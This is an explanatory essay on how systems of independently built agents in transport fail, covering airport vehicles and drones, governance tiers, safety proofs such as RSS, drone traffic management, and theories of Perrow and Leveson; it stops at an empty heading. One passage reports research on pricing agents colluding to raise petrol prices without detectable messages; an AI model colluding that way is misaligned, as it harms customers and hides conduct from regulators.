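# How systems of independently built agents fail: aircraft, vehicles, satellites and control towers

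## What a system of independently built agents is

Aircraft, cars, drones and satellites increasingly carry software that senses its surroundings and chooses actions without a person approving each one. Such a program is an agent, whether or not it runs in a vehicle. Agents that meet on a runway or in orbit usually come from different companies. Nobody designed them together, and new ones join while others are running. Even when each agent works as intended, the group can reach a state that nobody planned, which makes such systems hard to predict and audit.

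An airport brings a whole system of independently built agents together on one site, and part of such a system already exists. Singapore's Changi Airport began using two driverless baggage tractors on a 7-kilometre route between two terminals on 20 January 2026, according to *Changi Airport deploys AVs as driverless baggage tractors between T1 and T4* (The Straits Times, 2026). A tractor drives round an obstacle if there is enough clearance, and otherwise alerts a person in a control room, who watches two vehicles at once and can stop but not steer them. The Chinese company Uisee is the tractors' maker, meaning the body that builds or writes an agent. The airport company is their operator, meaning the body that runs an agent and answers for it day to day. People drive about 600 ordinary tractors at the same airport.

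In this illustration, which does not describe Changi itself, the tractors share the airport with other agents. An Airbus and a Boeing stand at adjoining gates, each running its own maker's flight software. A courier company's drone is flying to a landing pad beside the cargo shed. Software in the control tower puts the arrivals in order and gives the tractors their crossing times. Navigation satellites broadcast the signals that the aircraft, drone and tractors use to work out their positions.

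At 9:10 a third airliner lands, running a software version that neither of the parked aircraft has. At 9:20 the tractors' maker sends out an update that makes the tractors halt for any object hovering within ten metres. At 9:40 the Boeing leaves. At 9:50 a gate closes, and the tower software starts a second program to work out new tractor routes. It runs for four minutes and shuts down without appearing on anyone's list. Software developers already use commercial coding agents that start worker agents to handle parts of a task, as *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes.

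Each of these events changed the airport's configuration, meaning which agents are present at a given moment, which software versions they run, what states they are in and which rules apply. The update changed it even though no vehicle arrived or left. An airport like this is an open system, which means that agents join and leave while it runs and no one has a complete list of them. Even an airport this size has too many possible configurations to try one by one.

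### A system of systems

Engineers call such a collection a "system of systems". *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) proposed two tests for one. The parts must be operationally independent, so that each would still do useful work for its own customer if the system were taken apart. They must also be managerially independent, which means that their owners buy, run and change them at least partly for their own purposes. The imagined airport passes both tests. The tractors would still move bags if the courier company went bankrupt, and the courier company updates its drone without asking the airlines.

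The usual list, as in *Systems of Systems (SoS)* in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, has three further characteristics: gradual evolution, behaviour that emerges from the combination, and geographic spread. Changi's tractors show gradual evolution, since nobody finishes the whole system and hands it over at any point. The airport first tried driverless tractors in 2020, with a model from two French firms, TLD and EasyMile, and later turned to Uisee. It plans to have 24 driverless tractors by 2027, and the next route will bring in another company, the ground handler SATS, according to CNA's *Changi Airport deploys driverless tractors for baggage transfer after successful trials*.

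There is some disagreement about how much weight the three extra characteristics should carry. Maier explicitly rejected distance as a test. He argued that an air-defence network under a single command is an ordinary system even if it covers hundreds of square miles, while independently built and commanded weapons on one warship can form a system of systems. *Looking back and forward* (Cavalcante, Batista and Oquendo, 2024) requires all five characteristics, but takes geographic distribution to mean only that the parts are physically separate and exchange nothing except information. Under that definition, a system within one airport qualifies as easily as one that spans a continent, so the disagreement makes little difference for transport.

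People sometimes want behaviour that emerges only when the parts of a system act together. Cavalcante and colleagues describe drones that belong to several city councils and gather to watch a flood. Each drone steers by its nearest neighbours, and together they form a flock that splits and rejoins without anyone assigning places. Cavalcante and colleagues call the engineer's task an oxymoron because it means designing for unexpected behaviour. The engineer also knows only partly in advance which drones will take part, because each council buys and withdraws drones as it likes.

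*Urban Air Mobility as a System of Systems* (2025) contrasts a system of systems with a fleet designed by one firm. The parts of the fleet give up their autonomy, and their hardware and software are mostly alike. Members of a system of systems keep their autonomy, use mixed equipment and belong only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The paper also says that the fleet's designers foresee how the whole will behave, while nobody does in a system of systems. That distinction is too sharp, since the telephone network, one of Maier's own examples, suffered wide-area blackouts despite strong central control. Unlike anyone at the imagined airport, though, the single firm can respond to a surprise by grounding every vehicle tonight and installing one corrected version tomorrow.

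Maier used the International Space Station, then under construction, as an example of the trouble people get into when they overestimate their control. National space agencies were building its modules separately, as in a system of systems, but the modules could do little on their own, like the parts of a single machine. The whole station depended on one Russian module to stay in orbit, and the organisation in charge of integration had limited influence over whether the module would arrive on time, or at all.

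Maier concluded that when nobody controls the parts of a system, the only thing left to design is how they communicate. For agents, that design is a shared protocol, a fixed set of messages and rules that agents from different makers use to settle who does what.

### Who can bind the agents

A protocol needs somebody to adopt it and, usually, somebody to enforce it. Maier sorted systems of systems by the strength of their central management, from "directed" through "collaborative" to "virtual", which has neither a central authority nor an agreed purpose. Sommerville, in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, thought it better to classify them by governance, meaning who sets the goals and constraints and whether the members have agreed to follow them. The three tiers that Reid and colleagues, of Australia's Gradient Institute, published in August 2026 are close to Sommerville's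 classes. They wrote for organisations that deploy agents built on language models, and transport is not their main subject. But their tiers depend on which body can set binding rules for which agent, so they can also be applied to drones.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. This is true of the Changi tractors when they interact only with each other, and of a single company's robotaxis inside its own depot.

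Under *federated governance*, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. Each organisation can change only its own agents and relies on the agreement for the rest. Air traffic is an example, and Reid and colleagues use it as their parallel. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two control systems, but it is routine because both countries work within a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization.

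*Open environments* have no central authority. Participants may voluntarily adopt common standards, but an agent cannot assume that others it meets follow them. Orbit is the closest example of this tier. Governments license their own satellite operators, but no traffic controller can order two operators from different countries to move their satellites apart before a conjunction, a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. The operators rely largely on exchanging ephemerides, files that give a satellite's predicted path, including planned manoeuvres.

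Roads and drones are hard to classify. Traffic law binds every vehicle on a road, as rules do in a federated system, but it gives cars from rival makers no common way to negotiate a merge. Maier classed intelligent road transport as "collaborative/virtual" because no American body then controlled its standards and the participants would often have conflicting purposes. Drones are federated when their operators all use one traffic service under its rules. But Reid and colleagues define a tier by the *minimum* governance common to the agents that interact, so when a hobbyist's unregistered drone crosses an airliner's approach path, the encounter is open, however strict the rules that bind the airliner.

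### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Governance determines who can act on a failure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures themselves by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to reach it together. Hammond and colleagues tested this on a simulated road. They trained one language model on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling left, then gave both models descriptions of the same scenes. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs. Without that training, the same models failed in 2 of 40, presumably because they had the same habits. The results can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in traffic, because the experiment was small, the conventions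 were chosen to clash, and the models were general-purpose ones from an earlier generation, not driving software. But the experiment does show that training each agent more thoroughly on its local rule can make the pair much worse at coordinating.

*Conflict*, in their broad sense, occurs when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for the others. Robotaxis could come into conflict at airport kerbs. Waymo's cars already serve six American airports, according to AviationPros' *Airports Can Serve as Hubs for Transportation Innovation*. Suppose that three rival companies serve one terminal, and each keeps its empty cars near the door to reach the next passenger first. The waiting cars block the kerb, and all three companies' passengers are late. One option researchers have suggested to airports is a remote holding area, where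 each car waits until a passenger calls it.

*Collusion* is cooperation where people want competition. Hammond and colleagues give a transport example, the German retail petrol market, where sellers use pricing algorithms. Pricing agents can settle on prices above the competitive level without being told to, so drivers pay more for petrol. Reid and colleagues point out that the agents may not need to exchange any detectable messages, in which case a regulator looking for an agreement finds none. Miscoordination and conflict are the types of failure that lead to collisions.

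### An interaction failure and a broken part

In the airport example, the updated tractors halt for anything hovering within ten metres, and the courier's drone hovers and waits whenever a vehicle is near its landing pad. At half past nine, a tractor passes the pad as the drone comes down, so the tractor stops and the drone hovers, each waiting for the other. An airliner taxiing behind them also stops, and the drone's battery runs down.

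This is an interaction failure, a harmful outcome that arises between agents even though each behaved as its maker specified. Replacing the tractor with another of the same model and version would not help, because the new one would also stop at the pad. If a failed brake had been the cause, an engineer could have found it and fixed the problem by replacing the brake.

It is unclear whether the tractor's specification or the drone's would count as the broken part, since changing either one would have ended the standoff. A sceptic may say the tractor's maker should have anticipated drones that wait, but a specification can always be faulted this way in hindsight. The maker wrote the update without the drone's specification, which belonged to another company and could have changed the following week.

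The two kinds of failure can also mix. If a navigation satellite broadcasts a wrong time, the drone, the tractors and the airliners may all misjudge their positions. This is a common-cause failure, in which several agents fail at once because they share a component, a design or an assumption. An investigator needs an audit trail to distinguish it from an interaction failure. An audit trail records what information each agent had, what it decided and did, and when, in a form outsiders can read. Reid and colleagues note that, by default, each organisation's logs stay inside that organisation.

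Aviation has the most established way to measure how well agents keep apart. Collisions are too rare to count, so engineers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They generate millions of simulated close approaches from an encounter model, a statistical model built from recorded traffic, and run each one with and without the collision-avoidance system under test. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 0.1 means the system makes a near mid-air collision one-tenth as likely, at least in traffic that resembles the recordings.

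Some engineers and regulators think that common rules, or an authority with power over all the agents, can make such a system safe by design. Others think that nobody can foresee all the ways the agents will affect one another, so people can only monitor the system and repair it as it fails.

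## The case for common rules or a common authority

Engineers who favour common rules think makers can build their agents however they like, as long as all the agents follow the same few rules towards one another. One company's driverless car may plan its route with a neural network and another's with hand-written code, and neither company has to show the other how its car works. They only have to agree on rules such as how much distance a car keeps from the one ahead. If a proof covers any group of cars that follow the rules, nobody has to test every configuration or check a new car against those already on the road.

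### Promises that depend on other promises

Such proofs use what engineers call assume-guarantee reasoning. Each agent's maker states what the agent will do (the guarantee) and what the other agents must do for that to hold (the assumption). For example, the maker of a car driving in a single lane might guarantee that it never hits the car ahead and never brakes harder than an agreed limit, assuming that the car ahead keeps to the same braking limit.

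Each car's guarantee depends on the other cars keeping theirs, but induction over time keeps the argument from being circular. Suppose every car starts at a safe distance. If all the cars have kept their guarantees up to some moment, then every assumption has been true up to that moment, so every car also keeps its guarantee for the next instant. Repeating this step covers the whole drive. A crash would require some car to be the first to break its guarantee while all the others were still keeping theirs, which its maker has already ruled out.

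The guarantees and assumptions also have to fit together. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) requires each car's guarantees to fall within the assumptions of every other car, and if any car's do not, nothing is assured. Each car guarantees that it will follow one fixed order of priorities but allows for a wider range of behaviour in others, since human drivers sometimes break the law. The tractor and the drone at the imagined airport reached a standoff because the drone assumed that vehicles would move on, which the tractor had not guaranteed.

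*Rules of the Road* (2020) proves that no two cars will ever collide if every car starts with a safe backup manoeuvre and follows the paper's protocol. The protocol requires each car to keep a safe backup available at all times and to take no action that would hit another car or spoil any car's backup, including its own. Cars that never moved would also avoid collisions, so the paper adds a guarantee of "liveness", meaning that every car eventually reaches its destination. The tractor and the drone were safe from each other while they waited, but their rules did not guarantee liveness.

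### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known rule of this kind for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They accept that no car can be guaranteed never to be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway has no escape if one of them swerves. RSS is meant to guarantee only that a car that follows it will never cause a crash. It expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. The first is not to hit anyone from behind, and others include not cutting in recklessly and being careful where visibility is poor.

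To follow that rule, a car needs enough distance for the worst case. The car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the rule allows. The car behind takes a moment to respond and may even be speeding up during that moment. It then brakes at no less than an agreed minimum rate until it stops. The smallest safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

where v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car ahead, ρ is the response time, a is the most the car behind may accelerate during that time, b is the least it will then brake, and B is the most the car ahead will brake. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

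Two cars are travelling one behind the other at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The car behind responds in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² at most. During the response time, the car behind covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs up to 55.1 metres to stop, for a total of 65.4 metres. The car ahead can stop in 25 metres. The car behind has to keep a distance equal to the difference, 40.4 metres.

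If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, so the safe distance rises to 45.4 metres. A car that kept only 40.4 metres would hit the stopped car at about 23 km/h. If one maker designed its car to follow cars that brake at 8 m/s² and another maker fitted stronger brakes, the crash would be an interaction failure.

The proof is short as long as the assumption about braking holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the distance is less than d. A car may drive in any way until the situation becomes dangerous. It must then make the "proper response", which is to accelerate at no more than a during the response time and then brake at b or more until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the situation is dangerous.

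The argument is by induction. The car starts at a safe distance and cannot crash unless that distance first becomes dangerous. When it does, the gap is still just long enough for the proper response to finish without a crash. Afterwards the car is either at a safe distance or standing still, and the same argument applies again.

RSS suits an open system because a car works out its response to each neighbour separately and then obeys the strictest limit, so it never needs a list of the vehicles on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show how a single added requirement could remove this property. If RSS also required a car to speed up a little when another came up fast from behind, a car caught between that one and a braking car ahead would have to speed up and brake at once. Someone would then have to solve the problem for all the cars together.

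They also argue that counting accident-free miles cannot replace a proof. They want a fatality rate of one per billion hours of driving, which they estimate is a thousand times better than the rate for human drivers. Showing that rate statistically would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the count would have to start again after any change to the planning software. A proof about the rule still holds after an update, as long as the updated car follows the rule.

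*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design that makes this easier to ensure. A complex driving program of any kind normally controls the car. A monitor checks the RSS distance, and when the distance is too short, it switches control to a much simpler program that carries out the proper response. The complex program takes over again once there is distance to spare. The maker can change the complex program without redoing the proof, which depends on the monitor, the simple program and the accuracy of the sensors.

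### Brakes, ice and other unknowns

Koopman, Osyk and Weast examined RSS in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), with funding from Intel, which then owned Mobileye. They found that the formula misses some crashes because it compares only the places where the two cars come to rest. Suppose both cars are again doing 20 metres per second, but the car ahead can brake at only 3 m/s² and the car behind brakes at 8. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, since the car behind would stop well short of the other. But the car behind closes in before its brakes take effect, and it needs 1.25 metres to avoid a bump. The original proof had assumed that the car behind has the weaker brakes. Koopman and colleagues closed the gap by adding an equation for the missing case.

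Their other objection, which is harder to meet, is that a car can't know all the values that go into the formula. Braking depends on tyres, wear, slope, curves and the strip of road under each wheel. One car may brake on cleared tarmac while the next, slightly to one side, is on ice. For two cars at 25 metres per second, Koopman and colleagues calculated a safe distance of about 40 metres when both have good brakes on a good surface, and 727 metres when the car behind is on ice and the one ahead has excellent grip. People wouldn't accept a car that kept the longer distance on a dry summer day.

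Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised this difficulty. The car behind cannot know how hard the car ahead can brake. If it assumes no limit, it has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. In the example above, that means keeping 65.4 metres away, which is too far for traffic to flow normally. They propose that regulators set the values, which would differ for wet or icy roads and for human and robotic drivers, so that everyone knows what they may assume about everyone else.

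Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small classes, such as flat dry road or steep icy road, and proving safety for the worst case within each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right class. The car can use clues such as the temperature and whether it is approaching a bridge, since bridges freeze before roads do.

I think regulation is needed under either answer, because no proof covers both cars if their makers choose different values for the same road. Regulation would not stop every crash. If a car brakes harder than the legal limit because a boulder has landed in front of it, the car behind may still hit it, and the regulation establishes only that the car behind was not to blame.

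*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) made a different complaint, that the rules of RSS were not written in formal logic, so nobody could derive all their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later restated one of these rules, for following another car, in a form that KeYmaera X, a theorem-proving program, could check, and proved that it prevents collisions. The same method turns the checked model into working code while preserving the proof.

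### Drone traffic management

Drone traffic management (UTM) uses the rule-based approach every day. The operators' computers keep drones apart by exchanging plans before takeoff, a job that a controller does in ordinary air traffic.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's slides, *Listening Session Industry*, describe how drone operators coordinate their flights. An operator chooses an area and a time slot and submits them as an "operational intent" to a service supplier. Several suppliers can serve the same area, and each operator may use a different one, so the supplier checks the intent against those that other suppliers hold. If two intents conflict, the operator changes the plan. During the flight, the supplier helps the operator keep to the plan and tells the other suppliers if the drone strays from it.

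Drone traffic-management suppliers in north Texas share a protocol, the ASTM International standard F3548-21. According to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace, they find one another's flights through a common service built on the InterUSS platform, and a separate service confirms who they are. In assume-guarantee terms, each operator guarantees that its drones will stay within the space and time it has declared, and assumes that the other operators' drones will do the same.

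The FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) concluded that the standard should be able to keep apart drones from several operators and suppliers. It also listed gaps, including "availability arbitration", the procedure for deciding that a supplier's system is down so that the flights it was handling don't block everyone else indefinitely. Another was a way to check over many flights how reliably an operator's drones keep to their plans. This second gap matters a lot to the argument because the whole method assumes that drones keep to their plans.

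A supplier that offers conflict detection must show by testing that it follows the standard. The FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* requires it to submit a report from an accepted test harness, a program that puts the supplier's software through standard exchanges.

In July 2024, the FAA allowed two drone delivery companies, Zipline and Wing, to share airspace near Dallas, with industry managing the traffic under FAA oversight (FAA, 2024). Flytrex and Wing began sharing airspace there in May 2025. *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) gives Flytrex's results for January and February 2026. The two companies made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace around Little Elm and Wylie, and flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days. In Wylie, a Wing base is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations.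 The traffic management system resolved every conflict between flight plans, and Flytrex reported no airspace conflicts. As of January, 17 suppliers and operators were in the wider FAA programme.

This is good evidence that competing companies can run a shared protocol every day without phoning each other, but much weaker evidence about collisions. A system that let through one conflict in every 2,700 flights would still have about a 5% chance of completing 8,000 flights without one. The companies in Dallas had all agreed to the protocol, so the results are also weak evidence about drones or aeroplanes whose operators had not.

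American rules for such outsiders were still unfinished in early December 2026. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule to allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight instead of requiring each operator to get its own exemption. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the final version had been under White House regulatory review since 10 July and was due by 7 December.

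The most disputed part of the proposal is who gives way. A crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would often have to yield to a drone, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. In *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, Ray (2026) reports that many commenters thought rules that vary by area would confuse pilots. The FAA reopened comments in January to ask about this again. AVweb also mentions a later report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

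The European Union has had general rules for longer. Its U-space regulation, Implementing Regulation 2021/664, has applied since January 2023. In areas that a member state designates as U-space, a drone operator needs an authorisation for each flight from a certified service provider, which handles requests of equal priority in order of arrival. A companion regulation, 2021/666, requires crewed aircraft in those areas to make their positions visible electronically unless they are under air traffic control. The American proposal would let pilots give way to drones instead of making their positions visible. The European approach fits assume-guarantee reasoning better, because a pilot can hardly give way to a small drone that he or she hasn't seen.

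### The case for one authority

Other people doubt that any fixed rule will cover enough cases and would rather give one body the power to decide, as in air traffic control. A controller sees every aircraft in a block of airspace and tells each one what to do, so an Airbus and a Boeing never have to coordinate directly. The controller can give orders that no rule-writer thought of. In the airport example, a tower with authority over both the tractor and the drone could have told the tractor to back up.

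If two aircraft heading towards each other each decide alone how to avoid a collision, both may turn to the same side. A single planner can't make that mistake, because it chooses both turns. Davis (1982) notes more generally, in *Report on the Second Workshop on Distributed AI*, that when several programs share control, each has an incomplete view of the world, the views may contradict one another, and it becomes less clear how to make the programs act coherently.

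The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied the choice in the early 1980s. In *Distributed Intelligence for Air Fleet Control*, Steeb, Cammarata and colleagues (1981) compared six ways of dividing control among several processors, mainly for civilian air traffic. They thought dividing control could have advantages, including speed, cost and reliability, and discussed how different tasks would affect each arrangement. They worked out one arrangement in detail, in which each aircraft had its own processor to infer other aircraft's plans, plan a route and exchange messages. In *AUTOPILOT*, Thorndyke, McArthur and Cammarata (1981) described four versions of this arrangement, which differed in how much the aircraft communicated and cooperated.

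Steeb, McArthur and colleagues (1984) then ran experiments, described in *Distributed Problem Solving for Air Fleet Control*. They simulated aircraft crossing an area of 14 by 23 miles, each with its own planner and a limited view of the others. In their three main systems, the aircraft in a conflict chose one to change course while the rest kept to their plans, to avoid contradictory moves. In the first system, they chose without exchanging messages, by applying a fixed convention to the positions, headings and speeds they could sense. In the other two, they exchanged messages, in one to find the aircraft with the most freedom to manoeuvre, and in the other to find the one that knew most about the others' plans and whose own plans the others knew least. Steeb and colleagues tried each system on the same eight traffic scenarios.

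| How the aircraft chose who would change course | Near misses and collisions per scenario | Messages per aircraft | Fuel units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed convention, without messages | 4.3 | 10.9 | 96 |
| Most freedom to manoeuvre | 1.4 | 28.6 | 108 |
| Most knowledge of the others' plans | 2.3 | 28.2 | 101 |

The fixed convention did well in simple conflicts but quickly failed when three or four aircraft were involved. Choosing the aircraft with the most freedom to manoeuvre cut near misses and collisions by two-thirds, because that aircraft was often at the edge of the group, where there was more room. This method required nearly three times as many messages and used more fuel.

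This gives some support to the case for central control. Even researchers trying to spread control out found it useful to put one planner in charge of each conflict. There were still near misses, although every aircraft ran the same software and every message arrived, advantages that independently built agents would not have. But the experiment did not include a central controller for the whole area, so we can't tell whether one would have done better, and it covered only eight scenarios.

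### What central control costs

The most obvious drawback of a single authority is that everything has to pass through it. Smith, McCoy and Orasanu (2001), in *Distributed Cooperative Problem Solving in the Air Traffic Management System*, describe a tension between finding the best solution for the whole system and the mental effort of working it out. Because a human controller can follow only so many aircraft, the European project iFly (2011) designed a system in which aircraft at cruising height would keep themselves apart without controllers. It aimed to handle three to six times the traffic of 2005. For drones, *Game-theoretical approach to decentralized multi-drone conflict resolution and emergent traffic flow operations* (2023) argues that planning every path centrally is neither feasible nor practical because people expect so many drones.

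Defenders of central control reply that an authority can set routes and layers for everyone to use without planning every path. *Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) says that such structure sacrifices some efficiency to reduce complexity and increase predictability. It cites a comparison in which aircraft used the least fuel in completely free airspace, but a flexible system of layers did slightly better on safety, capacity and stability.

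The authority can also limit itself to forbidding actions. In *Model Predictive Supervisory Control for Hierarchical and Distributed UAS Traffic Management* (2026), drones plan their own routes and divide the deliveries among themselves, while a central program broadcasts only a list of what is currently forbidden, such as entering a corridor that another drone occupies. This greatly reduces the central program's work, but one of the paper's two simulated test cases had only two drones and 15 corridors, so it is a weak test of whether the program would become a bottleneck in a city.

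A central system is also a single point of failure. Outages at real control centres have shown that when a centre's computers go down, every flight in its airspace is affected at once. The usual answer is to have backups. Airliners already carry one, TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when the controller has failed to keep two aircraft apart. Spreading out the decisions doesn't remove every shared part. The drone operators in Texas make their own plans, but their suppliers all rely on the InterUSS service to find one another's flights.

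Defenders of a common authority have the least to say about its limits at borders. A controller's authority ends at the edge of the airspace that his or her country manages, and some engineers reject central rules in orbit altogether. Flights such as the one from Sydney to Singapore routinely cross borders, but neighbouring control centres cannot give each other orders, so at the border they depend on a shared protocol as much as the drone companies in Dallas do.

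## The case that failures between agents cannot be designed out

Some researchers doubt that rules or controllers can make a large system of independent agents safe by design, because a rule covers only the situations its designers thought of, and a controller can step in only after noticing that something is wrong. They accept the proofs that cars following a rule won't collide, but each proof covers only the dangers and neighbouring vehicles included in its assumptions.

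In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby describes how a system of proven parts can still fail. Engineers may prove every property they wanted but overlook one that matters. For example, a proof that cars never collide doesn't show that an ambulance can get past them. Engineers may also check agents in pairs and miss how a third agent affects a pair.

Suppose engineers at the imagined airport prove that the tractor and the tower software together always get the tractor off a taxiway crossing before an aircraft arrives. They also prove that the tractor always halts for a drone and so never hits one. Then a drone hovers beside the crossing, and the tractor halts on the taxiway in front of an airliner. Each proof is sound for the two agents it covers, and all three agents behave as specified. Rushby says the FAA certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines because of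 this kind of failure. The airport is never complete, so no regulator could certify it in the same way.

Putting one organisation in control of every agent would not remove the problem. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) studies this easier case and still warns that a collection of safe agents is not guaranteed to be safe.

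### Call waiting and call forwarding

Telephone engineers ran into this problem early and have held workshops on it since 1992. They call it feature interaction, meaning that combining two features changes how one or both behave.

Suppose a telephone customer has call waiting and call forwarding on the same line. Call waiting plays a tone when a second person rings, so that the customer can put the first caller on hold. Call forwarding sends a call to another number when the line is busy. Neither feature does anything when the customer answers a first call. But a second call that arrives while the customer is still talking triggers both features, and the exchange can't both play the tone for that call and forward it.

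Call waiting and call forwarding each work perfectly on a phone line without the other. If nobody has decided which takes priority when the line is busy, the outcome may depend on which program reacts first, so it can differ from one call to the next. Neither choice is right for everyone, since someone waiting to hear from a hospital wants the call-waiting tone, while a shopkeeper may prefer a colleague to pick up.

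Engineers can fix this clash with one line of code once they know about it, but the number of possible clashes grows much faster than the number of features. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 features make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Checking pairs isn't enough, as the tractor on the taxiway showed, and 100 features also make 161,700 groups of three. Just 20 features can form more than a million groups of two or more. Most of these groups are harmless, but nobody knows beforehand which aren't. Software versions multiply the cases again. If ten makers at an airport each have three versions in service, there are 59,049 ways to pick one version from each.

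Separate makers have no list of features like the one a telephone company could draw up for its own exchange, and some of the links between their agents don't appear in any interface document. Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues point out in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)* that machines also affect one another through their surroundings, when one machine changes something in the physical world and another's sensors pick up the change. Drivers on a busy motorway coordinate this way, mostly by watching how other cars move. Kopetz and colleagues call such a link a "hidden channel" when the sender is unaware of it and the designers have left it out of their models. The hovering drone was using a hidden channel when it waited, as its maker had programmed it to do, and the tractor's sensors registered an obstacle.

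Agents can also misread ordinary messages. If an American weather sensor sends a temperature of 30 degrees Fahrenheit as just "30", a European tractor may read it as Celsius and prepare for a hot day instead of ice. Kopetz and colleagues say that such mismatches have caused severe accidents.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory of such accidents after much of the core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to his encyclopaedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, four things went wrong there, and the operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made matters worse.

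Perrow concluded that accidents like this are inevitable in systems with two properties, complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. His book *Normal Accidents* (1999) gives the example of a tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a sunken wreck on the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the heat thinned it, and then leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Later a fire crew opened a door and set off more explosions, which came from three nearly empty gas cylinders just inside. The crew mistook the explosions for a sign that the oil was still producing explosive gas, and retreated.

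A system is tightly coupled when trouble spreads through it faster than people can respond. Its processes can't be delayed, its steps have to happen in a fixed order, and it has little slack. Cars following closely at motorway speed are tightly coupled, while tractors that can all park for ten minutes are not. Perrow thought a system was prone to these accidents only if it had both tight coupling and unexpected interactions. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it isn't tightly coupled, because it can find another teacher when one falls ill. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand.

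Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were built into the system, though he expected them to be rare. He wrote in *Normal Accidents*, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." His examples include ships that were about to pass each other safely until they turned and collided. Investigators found that the mariners had reasonable explanations for what they did, but small errors had given them a false picture of the situation.

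The theory also raises a problem with putting one authority in charge. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow says that tight coupling calls for central control, because the response must be quick and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But complex interactions call for decentralized control, because only the people close to the trouble can understand it. He found no clear way to have both without a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient.

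### Leveson's control structure

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, agrees with Perrow that complexity and coupling increase risk, but thinks he was wrong to assume that accidents begin with component failures. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft whose legs, software and engines all worked correctly. When the legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced a brief false signal, as the engineers had expected. The software treated the signal as a sign of landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

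Leveson therefore argues that asking whether a part is safe makes no sense. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens, but whether opening it is safe depends on what the valve is connected to. Safety consists of constraints on how the parts behave together, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. The people, rules and software that enforce these constraints make up the control structure, which runs from lawmakers through regulators and companies down to pilots and autopilots. Instructions pass down the structure and reports pass up it.

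Every controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of what it controls, and accidents often happen when that model is wrong. The lander's software, for example, wrongly modeled the craft as already on the ground. When several controllers share a task, each may also act as if another were handling it.

Leveson and Perrow disagree most about what to do. Perrow's *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011) says that some systems are "just too dangerous to exist", whatever people do to make them safe. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) calls this conclusion too pessimistic. It accepts Perrow's point that extra safety equipment can cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that had been added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But the paper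 says that Perrow considered only redundancy, meaning backups and duplicate parts. Engineers can also remove a hazard, or separate the parts so that trouble in one cannot reach the next.

This is a good answer for a reactor, which has one owner who can order a redesign. It is weaker for an open system, because someone must have the power to impose the constraints, and in orbit no one has that power over all the operators.

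### Four steps for one runway

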